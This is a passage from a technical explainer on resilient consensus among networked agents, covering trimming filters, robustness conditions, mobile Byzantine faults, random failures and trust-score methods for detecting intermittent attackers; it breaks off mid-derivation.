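A (2f + 1)-robust network is enough for the honest agents to reach agreement. To see roughly why, suppose they have not yet agreed. Those with the highest honest value form one group, and those with the lowest form another. By robustness, at least one group contains an agent with 2f + 1 neighbours outside that group. If this agent holds the highest value, at least f + 1 of those neighbours are honest and hold lower values, because at most f are compromised. The agent discards at most f lower values, so it keeps at least one, and averaging with it lowers the agent's own value. The full proof has to show that these changes do not become so small that the agents stop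 short of agreement.

A finer measure, *(r, s)-robustness*, also counts how many agents have r outside neighbours. For every two separate groups, one of three things must hold: every member of the first has r neighbours outside its group, every member of the second does, or at least s agents across the two do. With r and s both equal to f + 1, the attacker cannot control all of the agents that bring in new information. The conditions depend on what compromised agents can do and on whether f limits their number in the whole network or only among each honest agent's neighbours:

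| Limit of f applies to | Compromised agents send | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | the same value to all neighbours | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust |
| The whole network | anything, including different values | the partition condition below | the partition condition; (2f + 1)-robust also suffices |
| Each honest agent's neighbours | the same value to all neighbours | (f + 1)-robust | (2f + 1)-robust |

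The limit per neighbourhood can allow far more than f compromised agents in total if they are spread out. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), (2f + 1)-robustness also suffices under this limit if compromised agents send different values to different neighbours, and for every f, averaging fails in some 2f-robust network. However, not every network needs (2f + 1)-robustness. The four fully connected agents in the worked example are only 2-robust, yet they succeeded with f = 1. A network of n agents can be at most n/2-robust, rounded up, so (2f + 1)-robustness requires at least 4f + 1 agents.

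### The partition condition

Vaidya and colleagues found the exact condition for compromised agents that may equivocate. Divide all the agents into four groups F, L, C and R, where F has at most f members, L and R each have at least one, and C may be empty. However one does this, at least one of two statements must be true:

- Some agent in L receives values from at least f + 1 agents in C and R combined.
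- Some agent in R receives values from at least f + 1 agents in L and C combined.

Suppose some division makes both conditions false. Suppose also that the agents in F are compromised, those in L start at 0, those in R start at 100, and those in C start anywhere between. In each round, F sends −10 to L and 110 to R. An agent in L then sees at most f values below 0, from F, and at most f above 0, from C and R. The honest range starts at 0 if the low values are false and ends at 0 if the high ones are, so the agent must not go below 0 in the first case or above 0 in the second. It cannot tell which case it is in, so it stays at 0. The agents in R stay at 100 for the same reason, and the next round begins like the first.

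The proof covers trimming and any other rule that computes an agent's next value only from its current value and those it has just received, and that never leaves the current honest range. Vaidya and colleagues also proved that their trimming filter succeeds on every network that meets the condition. So if trimming fails on a network, every other rule of this kind fails there too, and an agent would need something else, such as a memory of earlier rounds.

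### What trimming costs

Someone has to choose f, and setting it too low or too high causes problems. Suppose seven fully connected agents use the 1986 rule with f = 1, but two are compromised and always send 50. The five honest agents all start at 20. Each drops one 20 and one 50, averages the remaining values and moves to 26. In the next round they move to 30.8, and they continue towards 50 even though they agreed at the start. With f = 2 they would have stayed at 20.

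Choosing f too high makes agents ignore honest neighbours. The six agents above would have agreed under plain averaging, and failed to agree only because they discarded values. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same failure in robot networks, where a robot may have so few neighbours that it always ignores all of them, even when every robot is cooperating.

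Under the partition condition, each agent must also receive values from at least 2f + 1 others, and the placement of those links matters. In one example from Vaidya and colleagues, f = 2 and seven agents stand in a circle, each sending to the next five. Each agent hears from five of the six others, which meets the minimum, but the network still fails. A network can succeed with few links if 2f + 1 agents are connected to one another and to everyone else. For 100 agents and f = 1, this takes 294 links, compared with 4,950 for a fully connected network. However, the three central agents have to communicate with everybody, which is hard for robots with short-range radios. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) argues that robustness requirements may be hard to meet in practice.

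Sparse networks may also converge slowly. The proof by Vaidya and colleagues guarantees only that the spread shrinks to at most $1-\alpha^{l}/2$ of its previous size every l rounds, where α is the smallest weight that any agent uses and l may be as large as n − f − 1. For 20 agents with α = 1/2 and f = 1, the guaranteed reduction in the worst case is about two millionths every 18 rounds. Actual runs can be much faster, but this bound is too weak to set a useful deadline.

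Checking robustness is difficult too. A designer would have to examine every pair of separate groups, and 30 agents have about 100 trillion such pairs. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no known method is fast on every network. A designer can avoid the check by starting with an r-robust network and connecting each new agent to at least r existing ones, which keeps the network r-robust as it grows.

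Random networks are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues showed that if each possible link exists independently with the same probability, a large network becomes r-robust at the same density at which it becomes r-connected. That threshold is

$$p = \frac{\ln n + (r-1)\ln\ln n}{n}$$

For 1,000 agents and r = 3, this is about 11 neighbours per agent. The theorem concerns the limit as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network of 1,000 agents. Still, networks like the one with two isolated halves are rare among random networks.

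Finally, an agent can trim only values that it can put in order, an obvious difficulty for language models that exchange text.

### Recovering the starting values

An agent that remembers earlier rounds can work with fewer well-placed links. In *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterative Strategies in the Presence of Malicious Agents* (2011), Sundaram and Hadjicostis let each agent record what its neighbours send over several rounds. The agents know the whole network and everyone's weights, so without attacks, each recorded number is a known combination of all the starting values. If no starting values could produce the record without an attack, the agent looks for starting values that could produce it with at most f agents breaking the rule.

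This works if the network's connectivity is at least 2f + 1 and compromised agents must send the same value to all their neighbours. The six-agent network meets this condition for f = 1, so its agents could recover all six starting values and compute the exact average, whereas trimming leaves them stuck. Pasqualetti and colleagues (2012) also use past values, to identify which agents are compromised.

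However, these methods usually require every agent to know the layout of the entire network, as Dibaji and Ishii (2017) note in *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks*. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos add that the methods require a lot of computation, and that an attacker may push honest agents out of their safe range before they identify it, which could cause drones flying in formation to collide.

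These methods also cannot catch an agent that lies only about its starting value and then follows the rule, as in the earlier case where one false starting value of 50 left all four agents at 27.5. Trimming does not detect the lie either, but it limits the result to 25. Detecting the lie would require evidence other than the values themselves, such as the trust observations described in a later section.

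### Reputation scores

Agents can give less weight to neighbours whose values look odd, instead of discarding those values completely. In *A Discrete-time Reputation-based Resilient Consensus Algorithm for Synchronous or Asynchronous Communications*, Ramos, Silvestre and Silvestre (2021) have each agent score its neighbours between 0 and 1 in every round. The further a neighbour's value is from the others on average, the lower its score. Among 10, 20, 30 and 50, the 50 scores lowest because its average distance from the other three is 30, the largest of the four. The agent then rescales the scores and uses them as weights. The lowest-scoring neighbour gets a weight of $\varepsilon^{k}$, where ε is a small number and k counts the rounds, rather than dropping to zero at once.

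Ramos and colleagues claim that their method converges exponentially fast and, for some kinds of attack, makes no false accusations. They assume that more than half of each honest agent's neighbours are honest, and that attackers send all their neighbours the same value at each step and do not falsify starting values. Their proofs also assume that each attacker's values converge, but some of the attacks they simulate don't fit this assumption.

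The six-agent network casts doubt on the convergence claim. It is connected and all its agents are honest, so it meets the conditions on the network. But each agent's only neighbour on the other side always scores lowest, and the weights $\varepsilon^{k}$ shrink so fast that their total influence is limited. According to the formulas, with f = 1 and ε = 0.1 the two sides stay more than 25 apart forever. A score based on distance from the majority penalises an honest minority in much the same way as trimming does.

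### A few secured agents

If a designer can make some agents impossible to compromise, the limit on the number of attackers disappears. *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani, 2023) requires the secured agents to form a connected group and every other agent to have at least one of them as a neighbour. In the six-agent network, securing agents 1 and 4 would be enough.

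The secured agents listen only to one another. An ordinary agent uses the lowest and highest of its own value and its secured neighbours' values as bounds, then averages every value it has received that lies within them. Values outside the bounds have no effect, however many attackers there are and even if they send different values to different neighbours.

The algorithm is for measurements that change over time, and the honest agents follow the average of the secured agents' measurements to within a bounded error. The drawback is that the measurements of the honest ordinary agents don't count, so four of the six agents would have no effect on the final value. The algorithm also depends on the secured agents staying secure, since the other honest agents accept whatever they send.

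## What changes when faults move between agents or strike at random?

In the previous sections, f limited how many agents could ever be compromised, but when faults move, it limits only how many are compromised in the same round. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a magnetic field that disturbs different sensors or robots at different moments.

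In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), Ostrovsky and Yung modelled moving faults on a spreading computer virus. They assumed that defenders can detect infections as fast as new ones appear, so only a constant fraction of the machines carries the virus in any round, although every machine may carry it at some point.

In later models, agents send, receive and then compute in each synchronous round. The attacker controls up to f agents at a time and can give up some of them to take over others. While it controls an agent, it can send anything in that agent's name and rewrite its memory, but it cannot change the agent's program or identity. An agent is *recovered* ("cured" in the papers) in the first round after the attacker leaves it.

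### How a single moving fault defeats trimming

The four fully connected agents from before are now named A, B, C and D, and they use the 1986 trimming rule with f = 1. A, B and C start at 10, 20 and 30, and the attacker makes D send 50. After one round, A, B and C all hold 25.

The attacker now moves from D to A and leaves 50 in D's memory. In the second round A sends 50 because the attacker controls it, and D sends 50 because that is the value in its memory. B, C and D each sort 25, 25, 50 and 50, discard one value at each end, and move to 37.5. If the attacker then moves to B and leaves 50 in A's memory, the honest agents reach 43.75 in the third round. They approach 50 just as they did under plain averaging, because the filter is designed for one false value and receives two.

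W-MSR has a further weakness when faults move, because an agent always keeps its own value, even though an attacker may have set it. Wang (2019), in *Resilient Consensus in Multi-Agent Systems with Limited Resources*, simulated a conventional filter of this kind with 14 agents that started between 0 and 8. A single fault moved from agent to agent and always sent −5. This brought the values of all the honest agents below zero, even though each agent had 12 neighbours.

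### Four models of a moving fault

The number of agents required depends on what a recovered agent sends in its first round after the attack. Four models give different answers:

- Buhrman, Garay and Hoepman (1995) let the fault move only along with the messages, after agents have sent and before they receive. The agent it leaves can compute a new value from what it receives before it next has to send anything.
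- Garay (1994) lets the fault move between rounds, but a recovered agent knows that it was compromised and can stay silent for one round.
- Bonnet, Défago and colleagues (2014), in *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement*, also let the fault move between rounds, but a recovered agent doesn't know what happened. It may send a false value, though its correct program sends the same one to everybody.
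- Sasaki and colleagues (2013) also let the attacker leave messages in the agent's outgoing queue. The recovered agent sends them unawares, so it can equivocate for one more round.

Bonnet and colleagues proposed their model because they thought the other models were biased. They found no justification for Garay's assumption that an agent can detect its own past infection, and they objected that Sasaki's attacker keeps control of an agent after leaving it.

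Bonomi and colleagues worked out what each assumption costs by using an older result on trimming with several kinds of fault. Suppose a agents equivocate, s agents send a false value that is the same for everybody, and b agents are visibly faulty, for instance because they are silent. Trimming then works in a fully connected group if

$$n > 3a + 2s + b$$

The three weights come from counting the values that an honest agent receives and keeps. It receives n − b values, of which up to a + s are false, so it discards the a + s highest and the a + s lowest and keeps n − b − 2(a + s). The lists of two honest agents can differ in a places, where an agent equivocated. Each must therefore keep more than a values to guarantee that they share at least one. Rearranging this condition gives the formula.

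The f agents under attack always count as equivocators and add 3f to the required group size. Up to f recovered agents add a further 0, f, 2f or 3f, depending on the model. The table gives the resulting requirements for fully connected groups. The column for exact agreement follows the comparison by Bonnet and colleagues, the next column comes from Bonomi and colleagues, and the last comes from Wang. In Wang's model, attackers must send the same value to all their neighbours.

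| Model | A recovered agent sends | Exact agreement | Trimming | Trimming without equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman and colleagues | a newly computed value | n > 3f | n > 3f | n > 2f |
| Garay | nothing for one round | n > 4f is enough | n > 4f | n > 3f |
| Bonnet and colleagues | one possibly false value to everybody | n > 5f | n > 5f | n > 4f |
| Sasaki and colleagues | possibly different values | n > 6f | n > 6f | – |

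The papers report these thresholds as exact, except for exact agreement in Garay's model. Garay's algorithm needed n > 6f, and Banu and colleagues lowered this to n > 4f in 2012, but Bonnet and colleagues still listed as an open question whether agreement is impossible when n ≤ 4f. Bonomi and colleagues later gave an impossibility proof for approximate agreement with 4f agents. Their proof compares what agents receive in a single round, so it is less informative about protocols that gather evidence over many rounds.

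The attacker can repeat this attack against trimming forever. Suppose B holds 10, C holds 30, and the attacker alternates between A and D, controlling one in each round while the other has just recovered and stays silent. The attacker sends 10 to B and 30 to C. B sorts 10, 10 and 30 and keeps the middle value, 10. C sorts 10, 30 and 30 and keeps 30, so the values of B and C never get any closer.

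### Why five agents cannot agree when recovery goes unnoticed

Exact agreement in the model of Bonnet and colleagues requires at least six agents for f = 1, two more than in the static case. Their proof assumes that some protocol works for five agents, A to E, and compares three runs:

- In the first run, C, D and E start at 0. The attacker alternates between A and B and makes both behave like honest agents that started at 1. By validity, C and D decide 0.
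- In the second run, A, B and E start at 1. The attacker alternates between C and D and makes both behave like honest agents that started at 0. A and B decide 1.
- In the third run, A and B start at 1, C and D start at 0, and all four are honest throughout. The attacker stays on E, which behaves towards C and D as in the first run and towards A and B as in the second.

In the third run, C and D receive the same messages as in the first run, so they decide 0. A and B receive the same messages as in the second run, so they decide 1, and agreement fails.

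The attacker can keep two agents lying at once by altering an agent's memory before leaving it. Before it moves from A to B, it writes into A's memory the state that an honest agent with starting value 1 would have. A then runs its correct program on that state and sends the false messages the attacker needs, until the attacker returns one round later.

### Agreeing, and then staying in agreement

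With at least 5f + 1 agents, the protocol of Bonnet and colleagues works in n phases of three rounds each. In the first round of a phase, every agent sends its current value and keeps a value only if at least n − 2f agents sent it. Two different values cannot both pass this test. Together they would need 2(n − 2f) supporting messages, but at most n + f are available because only the f agents under attack can support both values. With six agents and f = 1, the two values would need eight messages, but at most seven are available.

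In the other two rounds, the agents exchange lists of what they received. If no value has enough support in those lists, they follow the choice of a coordinator, who is a different agent in each phase. Once an honest agent has coordinated a phase, all the honest agents hold the same value, and later coordinators cannot change it.

The agents settle on a value in the first 3n rounds, but the attacker can later erase the decision from any agent's memory. After those rounds, every agent therefore sends its decision in every round and adopts the value it receives at least n − 2f times. Among six agents, at least four are neither under attack nor newly recovered, so a recovered agent can relearn the decision from them.

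Besides having enough agents, the group must have at least one that remains uncompromised for all 3n rounds, or 18 rounds in a group of six. Bonnet and colleagues cite earlier proofs that both this uncompromised period and the worst-case number of rounds for any protocol must grow at least in proportion to n. With static faults, consensus needs only f + 1 rounds, or two when f = 1.

Trimming does not depend on any such long-lived honest agent. Bonomi and colleagues showed that, with enough agents, every agent not under attack ends a round with a value inside the honest range, whatever was in its memory before. Those values therefore stay within the range from round to round, even if the attacker eventually visits every agent. This works only if a recovered agent can discard its own value.

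### Repairing the filter in sparse networks

Wang, who developed this part of his thesis with Ishii, Bonnet and Défago, changed the filter accordingly. Each agent discards the f highest and f lowest values, which may include its own, as in the 1986 rule. If recovered agents neither know their condition nor stay silent, each agent discards the 2f highest and 2f lowest instead. In Wang's simulations, these filters kept the values of all 14 agents within the safe range under the kind of attack that had pulled values below zero with the conventional filter.

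When the network is not fully connected, the repair requires each agent to have many neighbours. Wang proved that it works if every agent has at least half as many neighbours as there are agents, plus 2f + 1 in Buhrman's model, 3f + 1 in Garay's or 4f + 1 in Bonnet's. For 20 agents and f = 1, that is 13, 14 or 15 neighbours out of a possible 19. The proofs don't rule out that fewer neighbours would be enough.

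In Garay's model, agents need fewer links because each one knows whether its own value is trustworthy. Agents that haven't just been compromised use the ordinary filter and keep their own value. A recovered agent stays silent for two rounds. It may discard its own value in the first and uses the ordinary filter in the second. This works in every (4f + 1, 2f + 1)-robust network. Wang's example has 14 agents with eight or nine neighbours each, where the previous rule would have required 11. The agents reached agreement in simulation, but more slowly than in the denser network.

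Wang's lower thresholds assume that attackers can't send different messages to different agents. That might hold for a radio broadcast, but not for separate messages over the internet. In *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World*, Pan and Potop-Butucaru enforce it by giving every agent a tamper-proof counter. The counter certifies each message with the next number in a sequence and never reuses a number, so a compromised agent can't send conflicting messages for the same step unnoticed. Their algorithms for exact agreement need 3f + 1 agents in Garay's model and 2f + 1 in Buhrman's, the same as Wang's thresholds for trimming. The algorithms also require a tamper-proof count of the rounds and one agent that stays honest for 3n rounds.

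### Recovery on a schedule

In these models the attacker leaves an agent for no stated reason. A designer can force it out by restoring every agent from a clean copy at regular intervals, even if nothing seems wrong. Castro, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, added this *proactive recovery* to his protocol for replicated servers. The protocol can then tolerate any number of faults over time, as long as the attacker doesn't hold too many servers between one restoration and the next.

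Suppose four servers tolerate one compromised server (f = 1), and one restarts from a clean copy each day in turn, so each is restored every four days. If each new break-in takes the attacker more than four days, the attacker never holds two servers at once, however many it compromises over the years. The schedule doesn't help if the attacker finds a flaw that all four share and breaks into two on the same afternoon.

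Restarting also somewhat reduces availability. A quorum in this system needs three of the four servers, so if one is restarting and a compromised one doesn't respond, the other two have to wait. Besides a clean program, a restarted server needs correct data from the others, and a new signing key if the attacker has copied the old one. The mobile-fault models avoid the key problem by assuming that nobody can take over an agent's identity.

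Restarting agents on a schedule partly answers the objection to Garay's model, because an agent doesn't have to detect an infection if it stays silent after every restart and treats its memory as suspect. But this works only if the attacker stays until the restart removes it. If the attacker leaves earlier, Bonnet's model applies again, because the agent doesn't know it was infected.

### Faults that strike at random

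An attacker picks the worst agents at the worst time. Worn-out hardware does not, and it does not respect a limit of f either. Suppose each of n agents fails with probability p, independently of the others. The number of failures X then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that it exceeds f is

$$P(X>f)=\sum_{k=f+1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.0006 with four agents and f = 1, and about 0.000034 with seven agents and f = 2. The table gives the probability for groups of 3f + 1 agents, the static minimum for exact agreement without signatures:

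| Agents (f) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1) | 0.0006 | 0.052 | 0.348 | 0.525 |
| 7 (2) | 0.000034 | 0.026 | 0.353 | 0.580 |
| 10 (3) | 0.000002 | 0.013 | 0.350 | 0.618 |
| 31 (10) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00013 | 0.312 | 0.755 |

Large groups are safer if p is below one third and more dangerous if it is above. In a large group, the share of failed agents is almost always close to p, while the protocol tolerates a share just under one third. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, shows how fast this takes effect. For p below one third,

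$$P(X>f)\le e^{-2n(1/3-p)^2}$$

and for p above one third, the same expression limits the probability that the number of failures stays within f.

Small groups do not always follow this pattern. At p = 0.3, seven agents are slightly less safe than four, and even with 100 agents the probability is 0.22. Adding agents without raising f increases the risk, because more agents can fail but the group tolerates no more failures. Five agents still tolerate only one failure, so at p = 0.01 adding a fifth agent raises the risk from 0.0006 to about 0.001, and a sixth raises it to about 0.0015. The group becomes safer than it was with four only when a seventh agent allows f = 2.

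A small probability also adds up over time. Suppose each agent has a 0.01 chance of failing each day, and every failed agent is repaired overnight. Over a year, the chance that more than f agents fail on the same day at least once is about 19% with four agents and about 1.2% with seven. These figures assume that agents fail independently, which may not be true of agents running the same software or the same language model.

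Having more than f faulty agents removes the guarantee but doesn't always cause harm. Two agents that crash are less dangerous than two that send the same false value. With trimming, though, a single bad round can do lasting damage. Suppose all four agents hold 25 and two of them send 50 in one round. The other two sort 25, 25, 50 and 50 and move to 37.5. If the faulty pair then recovers with 50 still in memory, all four agents move to 43.75 in the next round and stay there. They can't return to 25 because the rule keeps them within the current honest range, which no longer includes 25 after the bad round.

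### Random links

Randomness can also affect the network while the set of compromised agents stays fixed. *Resilient tracking consensus over dynamic random graphs* (Shang, 2022) models a network in which each link exists in each round with some probability, which may change over time. The links need not be independent. The compromised agents can behave in any way, but each honest agent has at most r of them as neighbours.

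The honest agents have to follow a leader that is never compromised and whose value settles over time. They trim their neighbours' values as in W-MSR, but never discard the leader's. Shang proved that they converge to the leader's value with probability 1 if, in every round, the network has a positive probability of being sufficiently robust. In a sufficiently robust network, the leader reaches at least 2r + 1 agents directly, and every group of agents it does not reach directly includes one with at least 2r + 1 neighbours outside the group.

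The network can thus be too sparse in most rounds, as long as good rounds keep occurring. The probability of a good round must not fall too fast. If it halved every round, good rounds would almost certainly stop eventually, and the agents could fail to reach the leader's value. The result also doesn't limit how long the agents take to reach that value, and the honest agents' starting values don't affect their final ones.

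### The same attacker at unpredictable times

Pausing between attacks gains an attacker nothing against the protocols described so far, but it can help a great deal against agents that judge their neighbours by past behaviour. Suppose three honest agents use plain averaging, start at 10, 20 and 30, and ignore any neighbour that looks wrong in three consecutive rounds. A constant attacker that sends 50 pulls them to 37.3 in three rounds, after which they ignore it and stay there. An intermittent attacker sends 50 in the first round and in every tenth round after that, and follows the averaging rule in between. It never looks wrong three times in a row, so the honest agents never ignore it. After its tenth attack, in round 91, they hold 48.3, and each further attack moves them closer to 50.

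A stricter rule would also exclude honest agents if the evidence is noisy. Suppose an honest neighbour looks wrong in one round out of ten because of interference or a bad measurement. If a single bad round led to exclusion, that neighbour would have an 88% chance of being excluded within 20 rounds.

When faults move between agents, those that have recovered must be allowed back. This makes intermittent attackers harder to deal with, because a neighbour that misbehaves once and then follows the protocol could be a recovered agent or an attacker between two attacks. Forgiving it is right if it has recovered, but otherwise gives the attacker another chance.

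Evidence against an intermittent attacker builds up slowly. Suppose an honest agent looks wrong in 10 rounds out of 100, and the attacker looks wrong whenever it attacks and as often as an honest agent the rest of the time. If it attacks in one round in ten on average, it looks wrong in about 19 rounds out of 100. By the end of those 100 rounds, it has already pulled the other agents most of the way to 50.

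## How can an agent detect a neighbour that attacks only some of the time?

The votes and filters described so far use only the values that agents send. In a physical network, an agent can also examine the signal that carries each value and compute a *trust observation*, a noisy score between 0 and 1 for that one transmission. A higher score means that the transmission looks more trustworthy. The score comes from the signal rather than the value, so it can expose an attacker whose values look ordinary.

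### Fingerprints in a radio signal

The best-known example comes from 2017 work on robot networks by Gil and others. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A receiver builds a profile of each transmission by measuring how much signal strength arrives from each direction. Messages from the same device have very similar profiles. Part of the signal also arrives along the straight line between sender and receiver.

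A receiver can use these properties to detect two kinds of lie. In a *Sybil attack*, one device pretends to be several agents to gain more influence over the average. The invented agents have nearly identical profiles, so the receiver gives their messages low scores. The receiver can also detect an agent that lies about its position, because the agent's signal arrives from a direction that doesn't match the position it claims. Yemini and colleagues also list cameras, lidar and radar as physical channels that agents could use to check one another.

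A radio profile can't show whether a value is true. If a robot uses its own name and reports its true position but a false temperature, its profile looks ordinary. The theory below assumes that every attack lowers the average score, so it covers such a robot only if some other sensor can detect the false temperature.

In the formulas, $\alpha_{ij}(t)$ is the score that agent i gives to the message from neighbour j in round t. Rounds start at 0, so after round t an agent has t + 1 scores for each neighbour. One sentence in the 2025 preprint by Akgün and colleagues links a higher score to a higher chance of attack. This must be a mistake, because their assumptions and algorithm both treat high scores as a sign of honesty.

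The worked examples below use the average scores from their simulations, 0.7 for an honest transmission and 0.3 for an attack. Honest scores range from 0.4 to 1 and attack scores from 0 to 0.6, so a single score of 0.5 could come from either.

### A fixed threshold

Yemini and colleagues let each agent add up how far its neighbour's scores lie above or below one half:

$$\beta_{ij}(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k)-\tfrac12\right)$$

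The agent trusts the neighbour in round t if this sum is at least 0, which is the same as an average score of at least 0.5. The method assumes that honest scores average more than 0.5, that compromised agents' scores average less, and that all scores are independent. If a neighbour's mean score is a distance d from 0.5, the probability of misjudging it is at most

$$e^{-2(t+1)d^2}$$

With means of 0.7 and 0.3, d is 0.2. The bound is about 1.8% after 50 scores and 0.03% after 100.

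This works even if most of the agents are compromised. Each agent judges each neighbour by that neighbour's own scores, so attackers gain nothing by outnumbering the honest agents or by supporting one another's claims. The honest agents only need to be connected to one another by paths that contain no attackers. This is consistent with the classical limits on f, which apply to agents that have only one another's messages as evidence.

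### How an intermittent attacker passes the test

Suppose a compromised neighbour attacks in 30% of rounds and behaves normally in the rest. Its average score is then

$$0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.7=0.58$$

This is above 0.5, so the agent trusts the neighbour. In general, a neighbour with attack rate p averages 0.7 − 0.4p, so the agent trusts it whenever p is below 0.5.

Waiting longer makes the agent less likely to detect this attacker. The attacker's mean lies 0.08 above the threshold, so the bound that limits the chance of rejecting an honest neighbour also limits the chance of rejecting the attacker. After 500 rounds, the agent has less than a 0.2% chance of correctly rejecting it.

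A higher threshold helps only against some attackers. At 0.65, the agent would reject the neighbour that attacks in 30% of rounds but accept one that attacks in 10%, whose score averages 0.66. With any threshold below 0.7, the agent would still accept a neighbour that attacks rarely enough. At exactly 0.7, an honest neighbour would score below the threshold about half the time by chance. The agents may also not know that honest scores average 0.7.

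The same problem arises without an attacker. Aydın, Akgün and colleagues give the example of a noisy sensor that sometimes makes an agent report the wrong location (*Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, 2024). They also consider standard statistical tests, but these require agents to know certain properties of the distributions that the scores come from, which they may not know.

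### Comparing neighbours with one another

Aydın and colleagues dropped the fixed threshold and let each agent use its best-scoring neighbour as a reference. Akgün and colleagues kept the algorithm and extended its analysis. In each round, an honest agent does the following:

1. It adds up all the scores it has ever given each neighbour.
2. It finds the highest of these sums.
3. It trusts every neighbour whose sum is within a margin $\xi_t$ of the highest, and ignores the others for this round.

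The agent then averages its own value with those of the neighbours it trusts. From here on, $\beta_{ij}(t)$ is the sum of scores, without subtracting one half. Subtracting it would make no difference, because the algorithm only compares sums.

The margin has to grow at the right speed. The sums of two honest neighbours drift apart by chance, and the typical distance between them grows like the square root of the number of rounds. An attacker with a steady attack rate falls behind in proportion to the number of rounds itself. A margin that grows faster than the square root but slower than the number of rounds will therefore eventually separate the two. Aydın and colleagues used $\xi(t+1)^{\gamma}$, with γ between 0.5 and 1. Akgün and colleagues found that a more slowly growing margin is enough:

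$$\xi_t=\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)(t+1)\ln(t+1)}$$

Here ε is a small positive number, 0.005 in their simulations. The logarithm is the extra growth that keeps honest neighbours inside the margin.

For example, suppose an agent has three honest neighbours and one that attacks in 30% of rounds. Typical sums would be:

| Scores so far | Honest neighbours | Attacker | Attacker's distance from the top | Margin |
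|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72, 70, 69 | 58 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 600 | 424, 420, 417 | 348 | 76 | 62.1 |

After 100 rounds the agent still trusts all four neighbours. After 600 it ignores the attacker, while the honest neighbours remain well inside the margin. The agent did not need to know the values 0.7 and 0.3, how many of its neighbours were compromised, or how often they attacked.

The neighbour with the highest sum always passes, and early on that neighbour may be an attacker. An agent whose neighbours were all compromised would always trust at least one of them.

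The agent also repeats the test in every round, so it can readmit a neighbour it has ignored. Suppose a neighbour attacks in each of the first 100 rounds and then stops for good. It stays about 40 points behind, but the margin keeps growing and reaches 40 after about 283 rounds. The agent then starts trusting it again, so an attacker can regain trust by stopping its attacks for long enough.

### What the method assumes

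Akgün and colleagues prove their results under these conditions:

- Besides the fixed network and fixed compromised set mentioned earlier, links work in both directions and the honest agents are connected through one another. Every honest agent therefore has an honest neighbour as a reference.
- Scores for honest neighbours are independent from round to round and have the same mean, $E_L$, throughout the network.
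- A compromised neighbour's scores also have mean $E_L$ when it does not attack, and a mean of at most $E_M$, which is lower, when it does. Once its attack decisions are given, its scores are independent over time.
- Compromised agents attack often enough, in a sense explained below.

The attackers may coordinate and choose any values within a known range. The analysis extends to attackers that decide separately for each neighbour whether to attack and what to send.

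The newer method requires all honest neighbours to have the same mean, which is a strong requirement because radio links differ in quality. An honest neighbour behind a wall might average 0.65 instead of 0.7. It then falls behind the others by 0.05 per round, as would an attacker that strikes in one round out of eight. After about 3,250 rounds its expected distance exceeds the margin, and the agent eventually ignores it permanently. The fixed threshold of 0.5 avoids this problem because both averages are above it. Comparing neighbours with one another lets the newer method catch attackers that the threshold misses, but it can also mistake a poor link for an attack.

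### How likely a mistake is

An agent can make two kinds of mistake. It can ignore an honest neighbour or trust a compromised one.

To ignore an honest neighbour j, the agent must have some other neighbour whose sum is more than $\xi_t$ above j's. If that neighbour is honest too, the expected difference is zero. If it is compromised, the expected difference is zero or negative. In each round the difference between their scores lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the total can stray from its mean. Adding up the probabilities for all of agent i's neighbours, whose number is $|N_i|$, gives

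$$P(\text{agent } i \text{ ignores honest } j)\le |N_i|\; e^{-\xi_t^2/(2(t+1))}$$

For the other mistake, let $p_m(k)$ be the lowest probability with which compromised neighbour m attacks in round k, taken over everything it might have done before. By round t, an honest neighbour's expected lead over m is at least

$$G_m(t)=(E_L-E_M)\sum_{k=0}^{t}p_m(k)$$

The agent trusts m only if no neighbour leads it by more than the margin. In particular, the honest neighbour must have fallen short of its expected lead by at least $G_m(t)-\xi_t$. When this number is positive, the probability is limited by

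$$P(\text{agent } i \text{ trusts compromised } m)\le e^{-\left(G_m(t)-\xi_t\right)^2/(2(t+1))}$$

Aydın and colleagues' published version of this bound has a plus sign where their proof has a minus sign. The sign matters when using the formula because, with a plus, a wider margin would seem to make attackers easier to catch.

A wider margin makes the agent less likely to ignore an honest neighbour, but lets attackers stay longer. Of the two bounds, only the one for attackers includes the attack rate.

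Both bounds are conservative because they allow for scores that jump between 0 and 1. In the example with four neighbours, the first bound gives a probability of about 40% after 100 rounds. Under the simulated distributions, the sums of two honest neighbours typically differ by about 2.4 after 100 rounds, well below the margin of 21.5, so the real probability is close to zero.

### Why the mistakes eventually stop

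An agent can keep making mistakes forever even if its probability of making one shrinks towards zero. For example, if it erred with probability 1/(t + 1) in round t, independently of other rounds, it would never stop making mistakes, though they would become rarer.

The proof therefore requires the probabilities of a mistake to shrink fast enough that their sum over all rounds, which is the expected total number of mistakes, is finite. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent then makes only finitely many mistakes with probability 1. The network has finitely many pairs of neighbours, so there is a last mistake across the whole network, and from then on every honest agent trusts exactly its honest neighbours. The time of the last mistake is random, and the agents get no signal when it has passed.

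For attackers, Akgün and colleagues obtain a finite sum by requiring that $G_m(t)$ eventually stay at or above twice the margin. For honest neighbours, they rely on the margin alone, and here the preprint contains an error. Putting the margin into the first bound gives

$$|N_i|\,(t+1)^{-(1+\varepsilon)/2}$$

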